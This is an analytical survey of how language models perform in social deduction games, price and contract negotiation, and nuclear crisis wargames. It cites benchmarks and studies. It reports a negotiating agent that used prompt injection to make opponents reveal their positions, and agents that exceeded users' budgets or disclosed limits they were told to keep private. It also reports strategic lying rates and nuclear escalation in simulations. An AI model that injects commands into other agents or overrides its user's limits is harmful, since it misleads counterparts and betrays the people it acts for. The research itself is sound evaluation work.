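Win rates also depend on the size of the group and the number of liars. Foaster's 2025 Werewolf benchmark has six players, two of them wolves. Each night the wolves kill a villager, and each day the players vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win if they eliminate both wolves, and the wolves win once they outnumber the villagers.

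Suppose nobody has useful information and each vote removes a player at random. After the first night, three villagers and two wolves remain, so the village has a 2/5 chance of eliminating a wolf. If it does, the other wolf kills a villager overnight, and the village has a 1/3 chance of eliminating that wolf from the last three players. The village loses if either vote removes a villager, so it wins 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or 13%, of games. If the game starts with eight players, including two wolves, the village can still win after one mistaken vote, and its chance of winning rises to 23%.

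Foaster's villagers do better than this because two of them have powers. The Seer learns one player's role each night, and the Witch has one potion that saves a victim and another that kills a player. Villagers who win half their games under these rules are therefore doing much more than guessing, but the same win rate would be less impressive with more villagers or more powers.

### Patel's Clocktower games

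In Blood on the Clocktower, the evil team consists of a Demon, who secretly kills a player each night, and one or more minions. Each day the players vote on whom to execute. Good wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins by killing off the good players first. Good players have powers that give them information, but some of it is false because evil players can corrupt it and some roles mislead the players who have them.

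Patel spent about $20,000 on a harness and 386 games. In each game, copies of one model played the whole good team and copies of another played the whole evil team. In results he published in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, from which he estimated that it wins 92% of their games. When one model wins this often, a small change in the win rate changes the rating gap a lot. An 88% win rate would correspond to a gap of 346 points, and 95% to a gap of 511.

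OpenAI's improvement within the year was even larger. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish-language account of Patel's results, puts Astra 580 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. By subtraction, GPT-5.4 was about 150 points below Claude Opus 4.6 and would have won about 30% of games against it.

### An accusation between allies

Patel described one game in which Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. The evil team won with a sacrifice:

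1. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives information about who might be evil.
2. Alex, a minion, was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team whether or not the Baron is alive. He privately called himself "expendable" and suggested that Harper accuse him.
3. Harper did so, and the good players voted to execute Alex.
4. The Undertaker, a good player who learns the roles of executed players, announced truthfully that Alex had been the Baron.
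5. The good players concluded that Harper really was the Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and went on killing good players at night until evil won.

Alex had already pointed out to Harper that an Undertaker who saw the Baron would make Harper more believable.

The good players mistakenly treated a correct accusation as proof that the accuser was honest, although a Demon also knows who the minions are. Suppose they initially thought Harper was equally likely to be the Investigator or the Demon, and that a real Investigator's accusation is right half the time, while a Demon gives up a minion one time in ten. After the Undertaker's report, the probability that Harper is honest rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or 83%. But if a Demon would give up a minion half the time, the report is no evidence, and the probability stays at 50%. To resist the trick, the good players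 needed a realistic estimate of how often their opponents sacrifice a teammate.

In another game, Opus 5.5 played evil against Opus 4.6. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose at once. The good players had correctly identified the Demon and were about to execute him. But one of the minions could become the Demon if he died, so she knew the game would continue after his execution.

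She joined the Demon's accusers instead of defending him, and she proposed a test. If executing him did not end the game, the player claiming to be the Saint must have been lying, and they should execute that player next. The real Saint, who was sure that the Demon was guilty, accepted the deal. The Demon then used his last words to remind everyone of it.

The good players overlooked a second reason why the game might continue, which is that one of the minions can take over from a dead Demon. This happened 137 times in 1,560 games on Clocktower Radio, a public leaderboard for the same game. Every good player was a copy of Opus 4.6, so if one missed a possibility, the others were likely to miss it too.

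Patel picked these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. Still, earlier Claude models played much worse. In a few dozen games among copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or Claude 4 Opus, evil players mostly planned alone, although they knew their teammates. The Demon learns three good roles that nobody holds, which makes them safe to claim, but no Demon shared them with its minions until the prompt recommended it. The Spy, an evil player who sees everyone's role, never told the Demon which good players were the most dangerous. On the good side, a player in one game invented a rule, and three teammates repeated it as a reason for their votes. This account of the earlier games is one observer's impression, and the games used a different harness, so better models may explain only part of the change.

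### Which skill separates the models

According to Blanco, OpenAI's lead in Patel's games came from the good role, where its models were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. Blanco found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models nearly equal at lying. Clocktower Radio reports each model's win rate on both sides, which allows a partial check of this explanation.

Clocktower Radio uses eight players and plays every match twice, with the models swapping teams for the second game. According to its *How It Works* page, a program, not a language model, runs the game and enforces the rules. To imitate imperfect human memory, models must compress events into a fixed-size short-term memory, and into long-term memory at the end of each day. They must also consider several explanations of the evidence before they act. Performance improved significantly after the site added that requirement, even for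 models that already reasoned at length.

By mid-May 2026, Clocktower Radio had rated 27 models. These are some of them:

| Model | Rating | Wins as good | Wins as evil |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1,737 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1,712 | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,691 | 81% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,684 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 (low reasoning) | 1,681 | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,617 | 66% | 40% |
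| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,218 | 13% | 37% |
| All 27 models | | 60% | 40% |

Models with similar ratings can have different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro won more often than Kimi K2.6 on the good side and much less often on the evil side. DeepSeek V3.2 was close to average on the evil side but won only about one game in eight on the good side.

The figures for single models are rough. On 1 May, Clocktower Radio ranked Kimi K2.6 first, with a 74% win rate as evil over 34 games. Less than two weeks later, after more games, the rate had fallen to 62%. With 34 games the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so only large differences between the two columns are meaningful.

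Averages over groups of models are steadier. The eight highest-rated models won an average of 75% of their games when playing good, and the eight lowest-rated won 35%, a gap of about 41 points. When playing evil, the two groups won 55% and 27%, a gap of about 28 points. The models did not all face the same opponents, but the pattern is consistent with Blanco's account that models differ more in how well they detect lies than in how well they lie.

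Comparing models with each other is easier than establishing whether any one of them detects lies better than it tells them, because the good team's 60% win rate in Clocktower Radio reflects the rules as well as the players. That win rate equals an advantage of about 70 Elo points, as large as the gap between the first- and eighth-ranked models. If people won only half their games as good under the same conditions, the 60% would be some evidence that the models were relatively better at detecting lies, but Clocktower Radio has no human baseline. Its program also makes some choices that a human moderator would make differently. For instance, it always gives a wrong answer to a good player whose power has been corrupted, whereas a human moderator might sometimes give a true one.

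Clocktower Radio and Patel also disagree about GPT-5.4. Clocktower Radio rates it 64 points above Claude Opus 4.6, even at low reasoning, while Patel's results place it about 150 points below. Clocktower Radio's margins of error are 53 and 70 points, so chance in its own games is unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. The required reasoning and limited memory in Patel's harness may favour some models over others, in which case the harness also partly explains his 430-point gap.

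### Where the lies broke down in Werewolf

Foaster also rated models separately as wolves and as villagers. The Decoder reported that the first round had seven models and that each pair played ten games per role. GPT-5 came first by a clear margin, and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS came last. The benchmark records each player's private reasoning next to its public messages, so readers can tell a deliberate lie from a mistake. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a model may break a promise only because it submitted an invalid order.

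In one game of Werewolf, Moonshot's Kimi K2 played a wolf named Hugo. After a night when nobody died, Hugo asked why the wolves had attacked Alice. Alice noticed that only the wolves and the Witch could have known she was the target. Hugo then claimed to be the Witch and to have saved her. In its private reasoning, the model bet that the real Witch would not risk exposure by contradicting it. The claim protected Hugo for a while, but the real Witch eventually used the killing potion to expose the lie.

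How well a bluff worked depended heavily on which players heard it. In one game the Seer, played by GPT-OSS, correctly identified a wolf played by xAI's Grok 4. The wolf responded by claiming to be the Seer and calling its accuser the wolf. The other wolf backed it up, and the last villager voted with them. In another game, villagers played by Alibaba's Qwen3 noticed that two Grok 4 wolves defended each other every time and that one had received only two votes for mayor, its own and its partner's. The village eliminated one wolf, and the Witch poisoned the other.

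Grok 4's rating of 1,134 as a wolf therefore depends on which villagers it played against. It was also 34 points below Kimi K2's, but that gap is too small to rank the two, because each played about 60 games as a wolf and their ratings have standard errors of around 45 points.

Grok 4 Fast, playing a wolf, survived a true accusation without inventing any facts. It had just been elected mayor when the Seer announced on the first day that it was a wolf. It called the accusation an "overreach" that would divide the village, and the villagers voted out the Seer because complaints about how the accusation was made distracted them from whether it was true.

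Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places on Kaggle's Werewolf leaderboard in February 2026. Kelly credits them with spotting inconsistencies between what players said and how they voted, and using these to build agreement among the villagers. Google sees the game as a safe setting for studying deception because the same models play both the liar and the investigator.

Only language models played in the tests by Patel, Clocktower Radio, Foaster and Kaggle, so the ratings don't show whether experienced human players would have trusted Harper. People would also have varied habits, while the villagers in Patel's games were copies of one model and could all fall for the same trick.

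### Training on the games

Social deduction games are also useful for training because the rules determine the winner, so nobody has to judge how socially skilled a reply was. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3 models, then trained them further with rewards for winning. They used three games in which players coordinate with teammates and infer hidden roles.

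Before training, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 won 33% of these games against Google's much larger Gemma-3-27B. After training, it won 81%. Its win rate on three other social games it had not trained on rose from 39% to 54%. Better prompting added only about 6 percentage points.

A developer could therefore raise a model's rank in Werewolf or Clocktower considerably with modest training on similar games. The model also improved, though less, on the other three games, which suggests that some of the skill was not specific to the games it trained on. But Gemma was again the opponent, so part of that improvement may have come from familiarity with how Gemma talks and votes.

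## Bargaining over prices and contracts

A sale can leave both the buyer and the seller better off, unlike a game of Werewolf, which one team wins and the other loses. Suppose a buyer will pay up to $90 for a bicycle and the seller will accept as little as $60. Both prefer any price in between to walking away. Negotiation researchers call the gap between the two limits the bargaining range, and the $30 to be divided the surplus. At a price of $70, the seller gains $10, a third of the surplus, and the buyer gains $20. If the buyer's limit were $50, there would be no bargaining range and both should walk away.

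Neither side knows the other's limit, so each has to infer it from the other's behaviour, as poker players infer each other's cards. A seller who correctly guesses that the buyer will go to $90 can hold out for $85, but a seller who guesses too high loses the sale.

Contracts usually cover several issues, and the two sides rarely care equally about each one. For example, an employer and a job candidate might have to agree on home working and a start date. The candidate gains 10 points from home working and the employer loses 2, while the employer gains 8 from an early start and the candidate loses 1. If they agree to home working and an early start, the candidate gains 9 points overall and the employer gains 6. If they compromise halfway on both issues, each gains half as much.

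A negotiator's average gain is therefore roughly the product of three numbers:

chance of a deal × total surplus × own share of it

When the surplus is $30, an agent that closes 95% of its deals and keeps 45% of the surplus earns an average of about $12.80 per negotiation, while one that closes 70% and keeps 60% earns $12.60. Scoring only completed deals would rank the second agent far ahead.

### The MIT competition

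In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues had 253 people from more than 50 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other in three scenarios (the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer), for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The final paper, published in June 2026, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

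GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents reached more deals, and in the lease and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But they earned fewer points per completed deal than cold agents. Dominant agents earned more points per deal but created less total value for the two sides.

All of these effects were significant at p < 0.01, but that doesn't make them large. With about 200 agents, a correlation of less than 0.2 can reach that level.

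One agent, "The Art of the Deal", had instructions to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal, and it did well on every measure of value. The research team compared its results to Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, in which "nice" strategies did best. The parallel is loose, because Axelrod's nice strategies never defect first, while Therapist 2.0 was friendly in manner but pursued its own gain.

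The overall winner, NegoMate, reasoned step by step about its goals and its walk-away point before bargaining. It closed 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents. The agent that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made its opponents reveal their positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst to deal with, and it lost the overall prize because the ranking counted their satisfaction.

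### What a stronger model is worth

Every agent in the MIT competition used the same model. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models as buyers and sellers of 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its own budget. Talks stopped after 30 rounds.

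A comparison of 39 negotiations that every pairing completed gives an estimate of what a weaker model costs its user. GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models paid 1% to 2% more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 than DeepSeek-R1 paid when buying from itself. When selling to DeepSeek-R1, they received 7% to 14% less than it received when selling to itself. These are differences in price, so the sellers lost a larger percentage of their profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the figures mainly reflect the property deals.

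OpenAI's o3 negotiated the largest discounts as a buyer and resisted them best as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than most models. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit, 13 times that of GPT-3.5.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then traded for them over Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants exchanged the goods only in one all-Opus market, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

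In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku (p = 0.001). Across all 782 transactions in the four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did (p = 0.030) and bought it for $2.45 less (p = 0.015). These differences were about 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05, although the p-value for sellers implies that their advantage could be anywhere from roughly $0.30 to $5.10. The buyers' advantage was much larger than the 2% that Zhu, Sun and colleagues found, perhaps because second-hand goods have no retail price to anchor the negotiation.

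The employees didn't notice the difference. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold, or on prices once Anthropic controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This seems to conflict with the MIT results, but the MIT contestants had five days to refine their final instructions, while Anthropic took its instructions from interviews of less than ten minutes. Anthropic's participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and agents trading between rival companies might face much harder bargaining.

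### Which mistakes have faded

Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that agents sometimes broke their users' limits. The over-budget rate was 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, 6.3% for GPT-3.5, just under 3% for o3 and 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900.

Models now less often accept deals worse than walking away. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, tested 13 models in negotiations adapted from business school courses, and most never accepted such a deal. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did worst, avoiding them 95% of the time. But the researchers had started with 326 models and kept only those that reliably walked away when no acceptable deal existed, so the test left out the models most likely to make this mistake.

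Arithmetic has improved more clearly. GPT-4.1 calculated correctly 5.4% of the time and GPT-5 99.6%, while Grok 3 scored 15.3% and Grok 4 93.5%. All four models had passed the same screening.

Models still reveal private limits. In the 2025 consumer tests, many buyers disclosed their budgets when sellers asked, despite instructions not to. Sellers then anchored their offers to that figure, and some buyers paid more than the retail price. In Project Deal, an Opus 4.5 agent looking for a bicycle disclosed its entire $100 budget in its first post.

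In Project Deal, the seller of a folding bike asked the buyer's agent for $75. The agent offered $55, and they settled on $65. When both sides split the difference like this, their opening offers decide the price. If the seller had asked for $95 and the agent had still offered $55, splitting the difference would have made the price $75. First offers mattered in other sales too. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35.

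*LLM Rationalis?* compared human negotiators with four language models and found that people adjust to their bargaining position better than the models do. The models anchored their offers at the extremes of the bargaining range, whether or not they were in the stronger position.

Buyers with large budgets also conceded too early in the consumer tests. Their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller than those of buyers with small budgets, but part of that gap is unavoidable because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. Weaker buyers made the opposite mistake and kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one, until the 30 rounds ran out.

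Some forms of pressure work on models. Ruthless language mostly made the MIT agents quit negotiating, but prompt injection worked. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes sold below cost when the buyer's budget was lower than the wholesale price, but never otherwise.

Reluctance to lie seems to be only a small handicap. In PieArena's games between models, a language-model judge found that Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 34% and Grok 4 in 11%. A lie rate 100 percentage points higher than the opponent's was associated with a share of the surplus 3.2 points larger, so a model that lied 30 points more often would be expected to gain only about one point. Lying was often more common when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% in negotiations over several issues to 50% in price haggling, where the other side can rarely check a claim about costs or rival offers.

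### Longer negotiations

Models now almost always reach agreement, but they can take too long. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026), agents bargained over supply contracts and closed 98.9% of their deals, realising 95.4% of the possible surplus. They took an average of 2.98 rounds, while ideally rational bargainers, who update their beliefs about the other side after every offer, would have taken 1.25. After allowing for the cost of delay, the models kept 66.2% of the surplus, while the ideal bargainers would have kept 96.4%.

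Negotiators do better by holding out when delay does them little harm. In 2022 Green and Plunkett trained specialised agents on records of eBay negotiations. According to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), these agents outperformed people by opening with more extreme offers and bargaining for longer.

*E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026) had 18 models run an online business for a simulated year. In negotiations with suppliers, Claude Opus 4.7 kept the largest share of the bargaining range (81%) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 the smallest (60%). No model got a supplier to sell at cost. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's bargaining style.

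The models in that test also never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations they opened, a lapse similar to neglecting a written plan in Civilization. The toughest suppliers made up 11% of honest suppliers but received 4.8% of the spending. The models may have used good judgement, since easier suppliers may have been cheaper, or they may have given up on hard bargains.

### Against trained people

PieArena includes the most direct comparison with trained people. Students at the end of a business school negotiation course bargained with one another and with GPT-5. Zhu, Cui and colleagues also tested a harness that tracks what the other side seems to want and plans each round.

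The first test measured how much joint value two parties could create when negotiating a job offer with several issues. Twenty-three pairs of students did the exercise, and each model played 20 games against a copy of itself. The scores are averages, and a score of 1 means the pair found all the available surplus.

| Negotiators | Without the harness | With the harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
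| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Students | 0.874 | |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the students even without the harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse. With the harness, no model did significantly worse than the students. Copies of the same model may infer each other's preferences more easily, so these scores could overstate how well a model would cooperate with a different partner.

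GPT-5 then negotiated directly against the students over the price of a property. In 68 negotiations, it took 60.3% of the surplus. Its advantage was statistically significant both with the harness (p < 0.0001) and without it (p = 0.019). But GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some or all of its advantage may have come from that role.

In 40 negotiations over a job offer, with roles assigned at random, GPT-5 with the harness took 46.2% of the surplus, and the students, who had just been coached in this kind of negotiation, took 53.8%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.27), but with only 40 negotiations the test could easily have missed a real advantage for either side.

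*PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, a LessWrong post announcing the work, claimed that the team's agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation". The direct matches support that claim for price haggling but not for negotiating the job offer.

Comparisons with older models also found that people and models performed about equally well. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), Qian, Zhu and colleagues had people and models play the same bargaining games in groups. According to the summary in *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), the two reached a similar total surplus, but the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

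The best evidence that a language model can out-bargain trained people is GPT-5's record buying property from students at one business school. Students may be a fair stand-in for professionals, since Zhu, Cui and colleagues cite earlier research in which trained students did about as well. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and neither study tested the models of late 2026 against people.

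## Judgement in wargames and crisis simulations

A crisis between two states is also a kind of bargaining. Each side wants the other to back down, neither knows how far the other will go, and both lose if they fight a ruinous war. Governments and universities prepare for such crises with wargames, in which people play the leaders and deal with the consequences of their decisions over several rounds. Researchers now give the same roles to language models.

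Wargames and crisis simulations are harder to score than chess or poker because nobody can prove which move was best. For example, a leader who backs down may have prevented a war or given up a victory.

### How a simulation works

A harness assigns each model a state to lead and describes its leader, its forces and what is at stake. Each turn, the model reads a report on the crisis and a record of recent moves, then chooses an action. The options usually come from an escalation ladder, a list that runs from concessions through sanctions and conventional fighting to nuclear attack.

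After the players move, a formula, a human umpire or another language model determines the outcome. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in open-ended games a model's wording can determine both what a player attempts and what becomes true in the simulation. For example, if a player sends patrol boats into disputed waters and the umpire model describes a deadly collision, the other side must respond to an attack that nobody ordered.

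### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, led invented nations through a 14-day crisis. They chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war, and another model worked out the consequences. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, but every model escalated at first, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. Escalation followed no predictable pattern. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues (not the DipLLM team) found similar results in 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1.

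Neither result shows whether people would have behaved differently. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a two-move wargame between the United States and China. Models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest, how many actions the models chose and how aggressive those actions were depended partly on whether the models had to simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. The simulated players hardly engaged with one another, and describing their backgrounds did not make the models play like people with those backgrounds.

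### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne moved from prisoner's dilemma tournaments to simulated nuclear crises. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had more warheads and a cautious president, while the other had a larger army and an unpredictable premier. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

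Every turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next action. Each then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Each model also had to explain how its choice fitted its forecast. The two sides moved simultaneously and saw each other's announcements and actions afterwards. They could look back over the last five turns, and major betrayals stayed in the record longer.

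The ladder had 30 options. The models saw only descriptions, but a formula used a hidden number for each. These are some of them:

| Value | Option | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete Surrender | Withdraws and pays reparations |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Moves its forces back to where they were before the crisis |
| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | Launches a full-scale non-nuclear assault |
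| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | Announces that it is considering nuclear weapons |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | Hits a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Launches several tactical strikes and threatens strategic ones |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targets major cities and demands surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance |
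| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | Attacks the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points ended the game, and otherwise whoever was ahead at the end won. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces.

| Model | Wins–losses, no deadline | Wins–losses, deadline | Reached 450 or more | Reached 850 or more | Average forecast error |
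|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 86% | 64% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 64% | 36% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 79% | 29% | 149 points |

The wins and losses leave out the three games that models played against themselves, while the percentages include them.

### How often the models went nuclear

At least one side reached the nuclear signalling level in every game, and both sides did in 95% of them. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%) and strategic threats in 16 (76%). The one game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signalling in 40 turns.

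The figure for tactical use covers every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so a game could count even if no weapon went off. It is also a share of games, not of decisions. According to a LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model chose actions at that level at most 11% of the time. Readers of headlines about AI using nuclear weapons in 95% of wargames could easily miss the distinction between games and decisions.

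The models never chose any of the eight options below zero, not even a symbolic concession. The mildest option they used was returning to the start line, which they chose 6.9% of the time. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked with Rivera and Lamparth on the 2024 studies, had noticed a similar pattern. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," she said, as reported in Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

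Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, but a model chose it deliberately only once. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of being raised one to three rungs, to represent miscommunication or technical failure. These accidents turned two choices by GPT-5.2, at 725 and 950, into all-out attacks. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict, and that Payne still describes GPT as "willing to reach 1000". The objection is fair as far as all-out war goes, though the levels GPT chose were already extreme.

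Accidents affected 18 of the 21 games. The models had information identifying their own accidents, but none shared it with its rival, and they treated the other side's accidents as deliberate aggression.

Summaries also disagree about how often nuclear moves made opponents back down. In *Shall we play a game?*, his post for general readers, Payne wrote that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after tactical nuclear use. In the paper, 25% refers to all 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which involved no weapon. For actions at 450 or above, the main text gives 18% and an appendix gives 14%, or 4 cases out of 28. All three figures suggest that opponents usually did not back down, but the appendix figure comes from a small sample.

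### What deadlines changed

In nine games the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation score was 175 in the games without these deadlines, the level for deploying tactical weapons without using them. In the games with deadlines it was 900, between the levels for threatening to destroy cities and giving a final warning.

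In games without a deadline, GPT said it would show restraint and then did, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. In games with a deadline, that reputation misled them. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was almost four points ahead on turn 11 and took GPT's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT would test a nuclear weapon as a show of force, but GPT threatened Claude's cities and won.

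GPT won six games against other models, all of them among its eight games with deadlines. If those wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, this would have happened about 3% of the time (28/924). The pattern is therefore probably real, but deadlines may not be the whole cause, because the games with and without deadlines also used different crises. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has a cleaner design, comparing a baseline game with versions that have a known end, more than two players, or communication.

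### What counts as good judgement

If only wins and losses count, GPT's late escalation was good judgement. A leader who is behind on the last turn will lose if nothing changes, so any chance of winning justifies the risk. Payne's rules produced a winner no matter how many weapons had been used, unless both sides launched strategic war in the same turn.

Whether escalation is worthwhile in a wargame depends on how the rules score nuclear war, not on the model's reasoning. If the rules make nuclear war 100 times as bad as winning is good, escalating is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 100 times as much as it raises the chance of war. Even a certain victory would not justify a 1% risk of war.

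The models can't be clearly ranked on avoiding catastrophe either, because each looks safest under a different definition of it. Claude never reached strategic war, but it reached 450 or more in a larger share of its games than either rival. GPT reached 450 or more least often, and Gemini was the least likely to reach 850 or more.

Forecasts are easier to score because the opponent's move soon shows whether they were right. Claude was within 50 points of the actual move 66% of the time, GPT 59% and Gemini 51%. GPT tended to expect too little aggression and Gemini too much. But the ladder's uneven spacing distorts this measure. A forecast of border probing (50) counts as accurate even if the opponent launches all-out conventional war (100), while confusing a threat to cities (850) with a final warning (950) counts as an error. The scores would be more informative if compared with those of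 a simple rule, such as assuming that the opponent will repeat its last move.

A good forecast is useful only if the model acts on it. GPT recognised that its rivals saw restraint as weakness, but it stayed restrained in open-ended games. GPT-4 had also failed to act on correct forecasts in repeated games.

Scoring models by their agreement with experts avoids having to define a good outcome, but it assumes that the experts chose well. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match 17% to 33% of the time, which makes the second-round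 agreement hardly better than chance. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions as the exercises went on, though the models explained theirs mostly in terms of stability and cooperation.

A model should at least give the same advice when nothing important has changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (a Washington think tank) and the data company Scale AI, tested this. Experts wrote 151 scenarios without correct answers, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, with the options shuffled. In crisis scenarios, all five answers matched only 43% of the time.

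The models in that benchmark, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers to crisis scenarios. The two studies disagree less than Payne's much higher headline figures suggest, because his games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model that chose a nuclear option 15% of the time, independently each turn, would do so at least once in 93% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.85^16). Neither study covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4.

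### Objections and replies

Critics point out that some of the scenarios strongly encouraged nuclear war. One of Payne's briefings included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action", and another that "all options must be considered". But Claude's peak escalation was just as high in crises without such language, with a median of about 850 in both cases.

The goal of the game may matter more than the wording. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), models led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side gained new tactical weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether the goals or the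 free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

The models were also playing characters. The premier's profile described an "intuitive with bravado" style, and Gemini, playing the premier, cited that style to explain its unpredictability. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This shows that the models interpret the same role differently, but it doesn't show how any of them would act without a role.

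The framing of a question can determine whether a model answers it. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. Some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

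Models' recommendations also vary with the state they advise. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that differences between countries may be strategically sound, so they are harder to call errors than changes caused by the language of the prompt.

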